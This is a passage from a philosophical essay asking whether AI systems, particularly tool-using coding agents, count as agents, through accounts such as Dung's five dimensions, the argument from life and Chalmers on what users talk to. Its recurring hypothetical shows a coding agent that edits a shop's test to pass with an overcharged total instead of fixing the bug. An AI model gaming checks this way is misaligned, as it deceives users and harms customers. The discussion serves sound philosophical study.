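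Formosa and colleagues also say that AI systems can't learn from experience as they go, which is partly out of date. A model's internal connections usually stay fixed while it works, but a coding agent can learn from a failed repair that the fault lies elsewhere and save a note about it for the next day. Their criteria for basic agency come from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who require a system to interact with its environment, operate independently and adapt. But Floridi has described systems like ChatGPT as having agency without intelligence, so one can accept these criteria without accepting Formosa and colleagues' conclusion.

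Their case against autonomous agency is better. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the system can't critically revise. The comparison supports the claim that AI systems lack full autonomy, but it also shows that someone can lack full autonomy and still act. For example, a woman whose upbringing taught her never to question her husband is still acting when she cooks his dinner.

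### Sub-goals and stray goals

A coding agent forms many sub-goals that nobody gave it. To make the shop's test pass, it might first try to find where the program adds postage, then reproduce the wrong total. Popa is right that forming these sub-goals doesn't give the system a goal of its own, because they all serve a goal that someone else set.

She has more trouble explaining why the agent altered the test. The user had asked for a passing test only as a sign that the shop was charging correctly. The developers wanted an agent that would help the user, and nobody wanted a test that passed while customers overpaid. If the agent was aiming at anything, it was aiming at a passing test for its own sake, and in that respect nobody else shared its goal.

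Popa could say that the edit, like the rover's fall, failed to serve the design's purpose. This might settle who is responsible, but it leaves out a difference between the cases. The rover wasn't trying to reach the bottom of the hole, whereas the agent's edit was well suited to making the test pass. Human choices may explain why the agent behaved this way, but that doesn't show the agent was pursuing a human goal.

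### Where people's goals come from

People didn't choose most of their basic goals either. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar and a fear of falling, and our parents and teachers gave us many of our other aims. If goals that come from outside can't be our own, nobody has goals of their own.

Popa points out that AI systems, unlike butterflies, have designers. When we say that a butterfly has its pattern in order to avoid predators, we speak as if someone had designed it, but natural selection has no purposes. It isn't clear why this difference should affect whether something acts. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd because they found herding useful. The shepherds' purposes explain why the dog is so keen to round up sheep, but the dog is still the one rounding them up, and it isn't doing so in order to survive.

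*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) argues that even organisms get their goal-directedness from outside. Babcock and McShea call the external structures that guide a thing "fields". When a bacterium follows sugar, for example, the field is the way the sugar has spread through the water. They distinguish goal-directedness from self-direction, and they think agency depends on control inside the agent. Internal control seems a better test than who supplied the goal. It would count the sheepdog as an agent, and make the coding agent's status depend on what now controls its behaviour.

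One remaining difference between people and AI systems is that people can review their aims. A daughter whose parents raised her to take over the farm can decide to become a nurse instead. Formosa and colleagues call this more developed kind of agency autonomous, but a cat can't review its aims in this way, and it still acts. AI systems also differ from cats, which have something to lose. A cat that keeps failing to catch food goes hungry, but nothing seems to go badly for the coding agent if the test keeps failing.

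### Behaviour that a system has learned

Dretske offers a way to tell when the control inside a system is its own. He separates what triggers a behaviour from what explains why that trigger has the effect it does. A thermostat's sensor turns on the heating and not the radio because somebody connected it to the heating. For the bird that learned to peck at red pellets, the explanation is the bird's own past, and for Dretske this makes the pecking the bird's own behaviour.

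If he is right, a behaviour can belong to a system even if someone else wanted the result. A trainer decides which tricks earn a biscuit, but the dog still does the learning. Developers similarly decide which outputs to reward, and training then determines how the network's internal states affect its outputs, without a programmer setting each connection.

Butlin's objection about AlexNet suggests that Dretske's criterion is too generous, but the criterion also seems too strict. It excludes behaviour that an animal never had to learn, such as a spider building its first web, even though this looks like something the spider does.

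The criterion also doesn't capture a difference between the dog and the network. A biscuit works as a reward because the dog already likes biscuits, whereas a numerical reward can change how a network behaves even if the network wanted nothing beforehand. So learning may make a behaviour the system's own without giving the system a goal of its own.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Part of the dispute about borrowed goals arises because "autonomy" has more than one sense. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* examines the views of Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who accept that artefacts can contribute to outcomes and act on people's behalf, as a trading program does when it buys shares for a client. They also accept that machines can have operational autonomy, which is the engineering sense of the word. But they hold that only humans have moral autonomy, which involves choosing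 freely how to act.

Tollon objects that Johnson bases moral autonomy on a contested theory of free will, in which earlier causes don't determine human decisions. Anyone who used this theory to exclude machines would first have to show that it is true of people.

Tollon also objects to inferring moral responsibility from autonomy. Robert Sparrow, writing about military robots, said that the two "go hand in hand". Tollon imagines a drone that flies to a location and carries out a strike without further help. A human entered the location before take-off, but only civilians were there. The drone was autonomous in the engineer's sense, but the human made the mistake. A drone that picked its own target would be a harder case, but the example shows that operating without supervision isn't enough for responsibility. People can also make the reverse mistake of concluding from AI systems' lack of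 moral autonomy that they don't act at all.

Tollon also has doubts about the engineering sense. Following Richard Alterman, he points out that people prepare a system, run it, find a fault and rework it. The system's intelligence therefore depends on people and machine together, and Tollon concludes that we shouldn't call the system autonomous when discussing its design. The Bun rewrite followed this pattern, since Sumner had the instructions changed whenever the output went wrong. But this shows only that a system's autonomy is limited to particular stretches of work, just as a trainee may work alone all day even though a supervisor corrects her every evening.

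### The argument from life

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to explain where a system's own goals could come from. They start with the idea, common to many definitions of agency, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They then turn each part of this idea into a condition for agency.

An agent must first be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them together. A robot's parts are at least joined, but Barandiaran and colleagues think we treat it as a unit largely because it does a job for us. If every agent needed an observer to make it a unit, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress, because its chemistry produces the membrane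 around it and the membrane keeps the chemistry going. (Some critics reply that even this boundary depends on an observer's frame of reference.)

The condition of interactional asymmetry requires the agent to be the source of what it does, but the agent need not supply the energy. When a bird glides, most of the energy comes from the wind, but the bird controls its path with slight movements of its wings. Statistics about whether changes in the bird come before changes in its surroundings might help to identify the source, but Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that such statistics are enough. They want the agent as a whole to regulate its relation to its environment.

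That regulation must also follow norms, so things must be able to go well or badly for the agent. A Parkinson's tremor comes from inside a person's body, but it doesn't serve any of her needs or aims. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to persist. When it swims towards sugar, it follows a norm that comes from its own way of existing.

They define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that helps to keep itself going by regulating its interactions with its environment. Their model is a living cell, but they say that agency is not restricted to living organisms, so an artificial system with the right organisation would qualify.

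Popa uses their three conditions to grant AI systems minimal agency. But she takes the conditions from their opening description, which requires only "a certain goal or norm". Their full definition requires the norm to come from the system's own need to persist, and the designers' goals she describes would not meet this requirement.

### How language models fare

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models. They admit that these models can easily count as agents if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, a model can infer from a forecast of rain that you should take an umbrella. But they think this approach is too liberal, because an output isn't automatically an action.

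Barandiaran and Almendros think language models fail the individuality condition. People build a model, supply its power and keep it running, and nothing the model does produces or maintains it. After training, what it does no longer changes it. They find it hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

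They think the models also fail the normativity condition. A model doesn't start to fall apart if it answers badly, and the error measure that shapes it in training comes from outside. As further evidence, they say ChatGPT never realised it had made a mistake unless prompted to look. They grant that its outputs have a kind of purpose, because human writing, which is full of purposes, gives them their structure, and training keeps them within limits that people can recognise as sensible. But they hold that the model doesn't care whether it achieves anything.

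Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A model does nothing until a prompt sets it off, but each word it produces becomes part of its input, so it partly shapes what it produces next. Memory, planning and tools add to this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. But Leonard remains an agent even when he forgets what he was doing. His notes restore his ability to carry out long plans, which he already has a reason to care about.

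Barandiaran and Almendros classify language models as automata, which carry out operations without supervision but don't define their own identity or norms. In their terms, an operation gets its purpose from outside the system, while an action gets its purpose from the agent performing it. Under this distinction, an accountant and a calculator can perform the same task of adding up a bill, but only the accountant performs an action.

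Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". In their view, it lets people converse with a huge body of human writing, but no agent is on the other side, and the user supplies part of the experience of talking to someone. They still think language models are closer to some aspects of human agency than earlier automata were, because a language model can take a command in ordinary words and partly check whether the result fits it, while earlier machines needed instructions in a strict formal language.

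### Agents that keep running

The tool-using agents of 2026 change the verdict on interactional asymmetry more than the verdicts on the other conditions. An agent that works on a program for days chooses which files to open, and its edits determine much of what it finds later. It started because someone asked it to, but a plumber also starts work because a customer phones, and he is still the source of the repairs. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the plumber has norms of his own and the agent doesn't, but normativity is a separate condition, so this reply would count it twice.

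These agents also undermine one piece of evidence about normativity. A coding agent that runs the tests after each edit can detect many of its mistakes without a person asking it to. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept this and keep their verdict, because the agent still measures success by the user's request or by standards from its training.

As for individuality, saved notes give these systems some continuity. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), which describes experiments with networks of language-model agents, denies that such models have any meaningful memory of earlier sessions or any stake in how a session turns out. But whether a system can draw on earlier sessions now depends on what engineers build around the model. Still, a system doesn't produce or maintain itself by keeping records, and even a good memory doesn't give it a stake in anything.

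*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies the three conditions to a persistent agent on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Its claim about normativity is cautious. It addresses that condition only through an economic precondition, that a certain quantity must stay above zero.

A simpler case is a program that sells translations, pays for its own computing, and shuts down for good if it runs out of money. Its success helps keep it running, and it regulates its behaviour accordingly, looking for more customers when its balance falls. The program is closer to the bacterium than a chatbot is, but it is still far from a cell, which makes its own parts. A defender of the argument from life could also say that the program protects its balance only because someone designed it to, and that it might run the balance down just as readily if told to.

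But suppose the shop's agent also had to earn the money that keeps it running. It might alter the test just as before, guided by the same internal states. Defenders of the argument from life might call the edit an action if the agent altered the test *because* its survival depended on it. But if its bank balance made no difference to what guided the edit, it is hard to see how the balance could turn the edit from an operation into an action.

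Software might also acquire norms through something like habits. Barandiaran and Almendros don't think all norms come from metabolism. A person's habits support one another and make up an identity, which the person maintains by acting. Using themselves as an example, they say that a philosopher struggles to write a sentence correctly because he identifies as a philosopher, not because his life depends on it.

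The shop agent's note about preferring short functions is a small example of a pattern that helps to sustain itself. Each instance that follows the note writes more short functions, which makes later instances more likely to do the same. The pattern is very limited, since someone could delete the note and rewrite the code without affecting anything else the agent does. But engineers could build agents whose saved practices depended on one another much more. If habits can ground agency, being made of software is less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

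### Does self-maintenance explain what agency is?

A functionalist might object that self-maintenance explains how agency arose, not what it is. Natural selection favoured creatures that could find food and avoid danger, so the first agents on Earth were living things that looked after themselves. On this view, something that doesn't maintain itself could still be an agent, just as someone can count the stars even though people may have first learned to count to keep track of their goods.

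This form of the objection does not apply to *Defining Agency*, because the paper's conditions concern how a system is organised now, not its ancestry. A cell that formed by chance this morning could meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues require self-maintenance of an agent because they want to explain what makes an outcome good or bad for the system itself, not just for the people who use it.

A stronger objection is that self-maintenance often supplies the wrong norms. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a hunger striker refuses food on purpose, so neither succeeds by staying alive. Defenders could reply that the bee's way of life generally keeps it alive, even if this sting doesn't, and that the hunger striker is preserving her identity as someone with certain commitments. These replies are reasonable, but they make the need to persist less relevant to what a particular action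 is for. A functionalist can then ask why a simpler norm isn't enough. If a system chooses an action because it predicts a certain result, the action fails when that result doesn't follow.

Wong's method helps to assess this dispute, though it doesn't settle it. Accounts based on life start from known agents, as his physiologist does. If all our clear examples are alive, we will find self-maintenance in every one of them, whether or not it has anything to do with their ability to act. Wong accuses this approach of chauvinism. His main targets are accounts based on human reason or on nervous systems, but the complaint also applies to accounts based on life. He asks for reasons to think that other kinds of organisation *couldn't* support agency. He adds that engineers can build systems unlike anything that evolved, so the conditions for being an agent may differ from what the history of agents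 suggests.

His starting point, the contrast between being active and being passive, provides a test. Suppose a bacterium swims towards some sugar, and on another occasion a current carries it there. Both events feed the bacterium and help to maintain it, but it is active only in the first, because it controls the swimming. The contrast between the coding agent's edit and the garbled file name doesn't depend on the agent being alive either.

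As Wong warns, though, the contrast alone doesn't establish agency. Even a thermostat can turn on the heating because the room is cold or because of a short circuit, so an account of agency needs a further condition. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to have needs of its own. Tyler Burge, whom Wong discusses, instead requires behaviour to come from the coordinated functioning of the whole organism, and Butlin requires a system to learn from the results of its outputs. Either of the last two conditions would exclude the thermostat without requiring a system to maintain itself. Defenders of the argument from life would need to show that, under these conditions, too many systems would count as agents.

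The best reason for thinking that an agent must set its own goals or be alive is that nothing matters to a system with no needs. People often do things on purpose that they don't care about for their own sake. A clerk may not care whether anyone reads the forms he stamps, but he does care about getting paid or keeping his job. If every agent has to care about something in this way, a coding agent that cares about nothing is only carrying out operations, however well it plans them. But if an agent only has to choose steps because of what they lead to, a coding agent can act without caring about anything.

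## Does agency come in degrees?

Threshold accounts of agency name a condition that separates agents from everything else. Different accounts have proposed reflection, freedom to break rules, having goals of one's own, and self-maintenance. The shop's coding agent meets some of these conditions and not others. Some philosophers respond to such cases by giving up the search for the right condition. They think agency comes in degrees, perhaps in several separate respects, so we should ask how much of an agent the system is and in what ways.

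### Why some philosophers reject a threshold

Longin complains that the familiar thresholds for agency don't distinguish between AI systems. He thinks the standard conception, which he calls narrow, excludes them all because no AI system has intentionality that arises from the system itself. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, which he calls broad, admit them all, because any AI system has hardware or software distinguishable from its surroundings, uses computing resources to affect those surroundings, and has a goal such as reducing an error score. Each theory therefore classifies a program that reads X-rays the same way as a humanoid robot that holds conversations, although their capacities seem very different.

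Longin's solution is a scale with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow one at the top, and other levels between them. For one middle level, he borrows an account of how young children and apes keep track of what others are doing. If a girl sees her brother put chocolate in a drawer, and their mother moves it after he leaves, the girl may expect him to go back to the drawer. To do this, she only has to link his movements to a goal and register where he last came across the chocolate; she doesn't need the concept of a belief. Longin thinks few AI systems can do this.

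Like Popa, he reads the broad conditions leniently. A stricter reading would exclude both the X-ray program and the robot, so they would still be classed together. But a threshold doesn't have to distinguish between things on the same side of it. A mouse and a whale are both mammals, and neither is more of a mammal than the other. The middle level is also a strange choice, because a tortoise can walk over to a lettuce without knowing what other animals are trying to get.

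John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who are interested in the social agency of artefacts such as companion chatbots, have a more practical reason for rejecting thresholds. In a 2024 passage that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil quote, they say that studying agency by dimensions and degrees is more realistic and "more methodologically fruitful in the ethics of AI". A theory on which a chatbot is not an agent puts it in the same class as a hairdryer, even though a man who tells a chatbot about his day and takes its advice about his marriage has a relationship with it that he doesn't have with his hairdryer. Symons and Abumusab want to study that relationship without assuming that agency must look like an adult human's. This is good advice about method, but someone could follow it and still believe that there is a line between agents and non-agents.

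### A threshold that is not modelled on people

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that the traditional thresholds fail, but they think this is because the thresholds were modeled on human beings. Their own threshold uses three factors (accessible history, adaptive repertoire and external environment) and also requires a system to develop new goals. They say that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer or from nature, and that an agent then forms new ones from its own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open whatever else it finds. We can partly predict what such an animal will do from the kind of animal it is, but never completely, because each one has its own history.

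Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil base their verdict that language models are not yet agents on systems from 2023. They say that people still prescribed what chatbots should learn and how. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, could design and run chemistry experiments, but it had a fixed set of four modules and its memory reset after each experiment. The closest candidates were the characters that Joon Park and colleagues created for a simulated town. Each character began with a paragraph about its job, temperament and relationships. It then stored what happened to it, retrieved relevant memories, periodically summarised its recent behaviour, and planned its day. When the researchers prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of them invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. Park and colleagues said the characters were not genuine agents, but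 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one can make a case that they were, inside the simulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would consider a system a serious candidate for agency if it combined this kind of memory with Coscientist's access to the real world and could extend its own set of tools.

The shop's coding agent has much of this. Its notes affect its later work, and it can write a script and keep using it. It less clearly forms lasting new goals, since its preference for short functions mostly serves whatever the user wants done. So the verdict needs revisiting, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expected when they wrote that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper appeared.

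Defenders of a threshold point to how people treat agents. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. They also say that we rely on machines but don't trust them as we trust people. However, a user who locks her test files against an AI system is taking the same kind of precaution as the cat's owner, and she may have no opinion about whether the system is an agent. Trust also grows gradually, as when parents let a child use scissors before they let her use the oven. And a history or a repertoire can be larger or smaller, so defenders of a threshold need to explain how much is enough. The line could still be real even if it is blurred, just as some men are plainly bald although no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest.

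### Dung's five dimensions

Dung describes each system by its position on five dimensions of agency. He doesn't add the positions up, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. His definitions are easiest to understand when applied to a thermostat, a chatbot that only answers prompts, the shop's coding agent and a cat. He comments on chatbots and cats himself, but doesn't rate a thermostat.

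A system is goal-directed in the minimal sense if it aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. It counts as having such a goal if describing it that way helps us predict, understand or control it. A pocket calculator isn't goal-directed even in this sense, because there is no state it keeps seeking. A thermostat seems to be, because it restores the temperature after someone opens a window. The high form of goal-directedness is goal-directed control, which Butlin's model-based mouse has because it looks ahead to outcomes. A cat probably has this control too, though Dung says it isn't clear how common it is among animals. He thinks the best goal to attribute to a large language model is accurate text prediction, which gives the chatbot the minimal form. The coding agent has at least the minimal form, and has the high form if it gives up on a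 test because the user is about to delete that test.

A system has minimal autonomy if it can set itself in motion. ChatGPT, as Dung describes it, lacks this because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt, while the thermostat turns on the heating at four in the morning without anyone asking. High autonomy, which Dung illustrates with cats, also requires a system to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and to be able to develop goals its designer didn't intend. The coding agent needs a request to start, but then keeps itself going for hours, and engineers can set it to start whenever a test fails. If it came to aim at passing tests for its own sake, it would also have the kind of goal that high autonomy involves.

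Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else intervening. A system has none if it only gives information to a person who then acts. It has low efficacy if a person supervises and assists it, or if it acts only in a virtual world such as a video game. High efficacy means acting successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring. The cat has high efficacy and, oddly, so does the thermostat, because the dimension measures independence from people rather than how much a system can do. The coding agent is hard to place because it changes only files, but those files determine what real customers pay. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has less agency in this respect while scoring high on the other dimensions.

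The minimal form of planning is a learned sensitivity to what is useful for getting something else, as when the mouse goes left to reach the lever. Higher forms involve coherent plans over longer periods. Dung expects all mammals to have the minimal form and says that reinforcement learning typically produces it. The thermostat doesn't plan at all, since it has learned nothing. The chatbot probably plans to some degree, but it can't plan far ahead if it carries nothing over between conversations. The coding agent, with its saved notes, may well plan further ahead than the cat.

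Intentionality in Dung's list means acting for reasons. He doesn't separate its low and high forms as clearly as he does for the others, but having beliefs is a first step and reflecting on one's reasons is the highest level. He names humans, and perhaps intelligent animals, as examples. A cat plausibly has beliefs but probably doesn't examine its reasons. Philosophers dispute whether either language-model system has beliefs. The coding agent may write that it ought to leave the test alone because the user relies on it, but a chatbot could write that too.

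| | Thermostat | Prompt-only chatbot | Shop's coding agent | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal, perhaps high | Probably high |
| Autonomy | Minimal | None | Minimal or more, once started | High |
| Efficacy | High | None | At least low | High |
| Planning | None | Minimal | Well above minimal | At least minimal |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Disputed | Perhaps low |

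Dung says one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the cat has more agency than the thermostat, and the coding agent has more than the chatbot. The rule doesn't rank the coding agent against the cat, because the coding agent scores higher on planning and the cat scores higher on autonomy. It also doesn't rank the chatbot above the thermostat, because the thermostat needs no prompting and heats a real room. Anyone who finds this absurd may be thinking of intelligence, which Dung treats as a different property.

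His remarks about language models mostly describe systems without tools, as he notes when he denies that they have efficacy. Tools and saved notes give a system some efficacy, let it plan over several days instead of one conversation, and give it some autonomy while it works. They don't obviously affect intentionality, because a chatbot and a coding agent may run the same model, with the same beliefs or lack of them.

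### A more recent list

The autonomy dimension combines two things that can come apart. A language model learned nearly everything it can do, yet it scores nothing if it waits for a prompt. A spider starts moving by itself but builds its first web without having learned how. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, treat learning and autonomy separately. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

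- representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
- having or acquiring goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to possible actions
- selecting and starting an action
- planning over time and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all of this more or less without outside control

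Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is an agent, as long as we remember its limits. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but the current would be carrying it. They take the same view of a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks for dust. A motion-sensitive light switch, which always responds in the same way, has only the most basic form of agency, and they don't think that amounts to much.

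Chai and Railton group these capacities because together they allow a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change. The coding agent might expect that removing a duplicate postage charge will bring the total down to £12. It makes the edit, runs the test, sees £14 again and looks for another cause. Each step depends on the others, and acting also shows the system that its expectation was wrong.

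Chai and Railton also sort present AI agents into kinds. Digital agents, including coding agents such as Claude Code, work on software and websites. Embodied agents, such as robots and driverless cars, act physically. Between them are perceptual agents, such as smart glasses that watch the wearer do a task and tell her what to do next. In most of these systems, people still set the final goal and the system works out sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton don't think agency requires this arrangement, since animals and people also revise their final goals. They treat setting one's own goals as one way a profile can be higher.

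### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi holds that AI systems already act, but without intelligence. In 2023 he wrote that we have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". He restated this view in 2025 and added that agency can be realised in many ways, so animals, organisations and machines could all have it without sharing a human kind of mind. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a talk by Floridi, reports his suggestion that we stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. On Dung's dimensions, such a system would do well on some or all of the first four and have no intentionality.

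Van Lier raises two objections in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. The first is that ChatGPT doesn't produce a meaningful text alone. Someone has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections, and that person understands what she is doing, so the ability to act hasn't separated from intelligence. The second, which follows Sven Nyholm, is that a collaborative agent performs the act. This agent consists of the model and its user, with the user in charge, and it isn't free of intelligence because the user is a thinking person.

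The objections apply better to the chatbots of 2023 than to the shop's coding agent. The user typed one sentence, and the system opened files, ran tests and made the edit while she was doing something else. She can hardly have supervised a change she didn't know about. Even close supervision wouldn't settle what the model itself can do. When a blind man and his guide dog cross a road together, we can't judge the dog's intelligence from the man's. Floridi still needs to show that the model does its part without understanding anything, and the experiments on belief-like states inside models make that less obvious than it seemed in 2023.

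Van Lier also thinks that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to explain much. Floridi and Sanders start from a definition on which anything that affects its environment is an agent, and they accept that it doesn't distinguish a man from an earthquake. But Van Lier's criticism overlooks the criteria they add, which require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive. An earthquake doesn't adapt to what happens to it, so it isn't an agent by these criteria. The criteria may still be too weak, however. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three and yet aren't agents.

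### Does a profile answer the question?

A threshold theorist could accept every entry in the table and still ask whether the coding agent *acts*. Dung's answer is that anything minimally goal-directed is an agent to some degree. A system that lacks minimal goal-directedness can't score on any other dimension, so it isn't an agent at all. His example is a robot that picks its movements at random. Such a robot moves by itself and knocks things over, but it isn't pursuing anything. So Dung's account also sets a threshold, though a very low one, since bacteria and chess programs are above it and the thermostat seems to be as well.

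This threshold also explains why he thinks the five dimensions measure one thing. The other four describe how a system pursues its goals: whether it does so independently, with effects on the world, over a long period, and for reasons it owns. But his view then depends heavily on what counts as having a goal. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right that real goals come from a system's need to keep itself going, the coding agent's profile shows how sophisticated an automaton it is, not how much agency it has. Measuring the system more finely can't settle that dispute.

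Dung doesn't claim to settle the question. He assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe the differences between AI systems. He also says his proposal can be read either as a theory of what agency is, with its usefulness counting as evidence that it is true, or as a useful way to talk. On the second reading, the proposal replaces the original question with a different one. That might be an improvement, but it gives those who set a threshold for agency, like Swanepoel, no reason to abandon it.

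Which dimensions of the profile matter most depends on what we are using it for. If we are worried that an AI system might seek power over people, Dung thinks goal-directedness is probably necessary for that danger, and that autonomy, efficacy and long-term planning make it greater. He can't say whether intentionality raises or lowers the danger, since a system that reflects on its goals might be harder to control or less likely to pursue them ruthlessly. If we are asking whether a system matters morally for its own sake, intentionality may be the most important dimension, because endorsing one's interests could be a way of caring about them. Efficacy hardly seems relevant to that question, since the patient with locked-in syndrome can do very little but still matters morally. The shop's user mainly needs to know what her system can change without her, and for how long.

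A system could score high on the first four dimensions and still not act, as the standard conception understands action. Dung holds that the dimensions are conceptually independent, except that the others presuppose goal-directedness, so a program might plan for months and run a factory without having any reasons of its own. He would call it an agent that lacks intentional agency. Defenders of the standard conception would say that it does nothing at all, because none of its behaviour is intentional. The disagreement is only partly verbal. If the program closed the factory, Dung would explain this as something it did in pursuit of a goal, while defenders of the standard conception would explain it as the unintended output of a complicated process.

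One could also draw a line inside Dung's space, at the high form of goal-directedness. That would exclude the thermostat, probably include the cat, and include the coding agent if it chooses edits for their expected results. This line wouldn't require reflection, which is an advantage, since toddlers act without reflecting. But people often act out of habit, as when a woman locks her front door without thinking about burglars, so the line would have to depend on whether a system can choose actions for their expected results, even if it doesn't always do so.

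Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the idea of scoring individuals. They argue that agency can't be located in a system or measured. In their view, it emerges from social interactions, and its status can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. They add that companies have an incentive to present their models as agents, because this can shift blame from developers onto the software. The warning about blame is sensible, but not every entry in a profile depends on the observer. For example, a user can check whether a program can edit a file without a person's approval. Their point about location is harder to dismiss. When an engineer connects the chatbot's model to a set of tools, its efficacy rises although nothing inside the model has changed, so the score must belong to a larger system that includes the tools.

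## Which thing would the agent be?

Identifying what performed an action can be as hard as identifying what has efficacy. In "The AI system changed the test", "the AI system" could refer to several things, and an argument that one of them acts may not apply to the others.

Suppose the shop's job is too long for one context window. In the morning, an instance of the model finds that the postage calculation is wrong and plans to fix it. It runs out of room, saves a note saying "Total is £14, should be £12. Make the test pass", and stops. In the afternoon, a new instance, running in another data centre, reads the note and changes the test to check for £14.

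At least six things might have made that change. The weights are the stored numbers that training produced. A running copy is the model as particular machines run it. An instance is the model at work on one conversation or one stretch of a task, whichever machines do the computing. The character is the helpful assistant, or whoever else the model's text presents. The equipped system is the model with its tools, permissions and saved notes. The group is all the instances working on the shop's program. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists similar ways to think of an AI self, including one not listed here, a model's lineage.

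| Candidate | It persists as long as | It has a goal if | It is the source of the edit if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers exist somewhere | training left one aim in them that holds across jobs | that aim explains the edit |
| Running copy | the same machines keep running the model | one aim governs everything those machines process | that aim guides the edit |
| Instance | the conversation continues | a state formed in the conversation works as an aim | that state guides the edit |
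| Character | later text expresses the same dispositions | the character steadily pursues something | the character's aim explains the edit |
| Equipped system | enough of the model, tools and notes stay together | model and notes keep the work directed at one result | the parts jointly control the edit |
| Group | the instances keep coordinating | the group settles on an aim and corrects members that depart from it | the group's procedure leads to the edit |

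The morning instance planned a repair but stopped running before the edit, which the afternoon instance made without ever having the plan. The weights were the same all day, but thousands of unrelated jobs were using them too. So whether one agent dropped its plan or another agent took over depends on which candidate we count as the agent.

### Chalmers on what we talk to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers asks a version of this question about chatbots. He often gets emails from people who believe that an AI with projects of its own has emerged from their long conversations with a language model. He wants to know what they are talking to, without assuming that it has real beliefs.

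He therefore introduces the term "quasi-belief". Something quasi-believes that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as if it believed that it is raining. Interpretivists hold that this is all there is to believing, but Chalmers leaves that open. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as admitting that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robotic vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon complains that the term is therefore of little help, because it would also fit ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. But Chalmers can use the term to ask which thing would have the beliefs before anyone has settled whether they are real. Because quasi-beliefs may not be real beliefs, what he calls a "quasi-agent" may not be an agent on the standard conception.

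*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for preferring some candidates to others. He wants something that processes what the user types, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has a coherent set of apparent beliefs and desires that match the ones we attribute to it. The model, considered as an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it. A running copy of the model is also unsuitable, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and the same machine may be handling many other conversations at once.

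An instance doesn't depend on any particular machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though computers around the world implement it. The comparison shows that a thing can persist without its own hardware, but not that it can act, because a shopping cart doesn't act.

Chalmers also sees a problem with identifying the agent as an instance. A company may switch a conversation from a fast model to one that reasons at length, and he thinks the user is still talking to the same thing. So he identifies that thing with a *thread*, a series of instances that each take over the conversational history of the one before. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home. He leans towards the view that psychological continuity, rather than a shared body,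 makes someone the same individual over time.

On Chalmers's definition, the shop's two instances probably don't form a thread, because the afternoon instance received a note instead of the history. He describes the relation between successive instances as "roughly" one of memory, and a very full note might come close to that, but this one left out the plan to repair the calculation. A human programmer could also have used the note to continue the job, and nobody would say that she had become the same agent as the instance that wrote it.

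### What passes from one instance to the next

Jonathan Birch thinks that even an ordinary conversation has no lasting participant on the machine's side. In his view, only a written record connects one step to the next, so the companion users seem to meet is an illusion.

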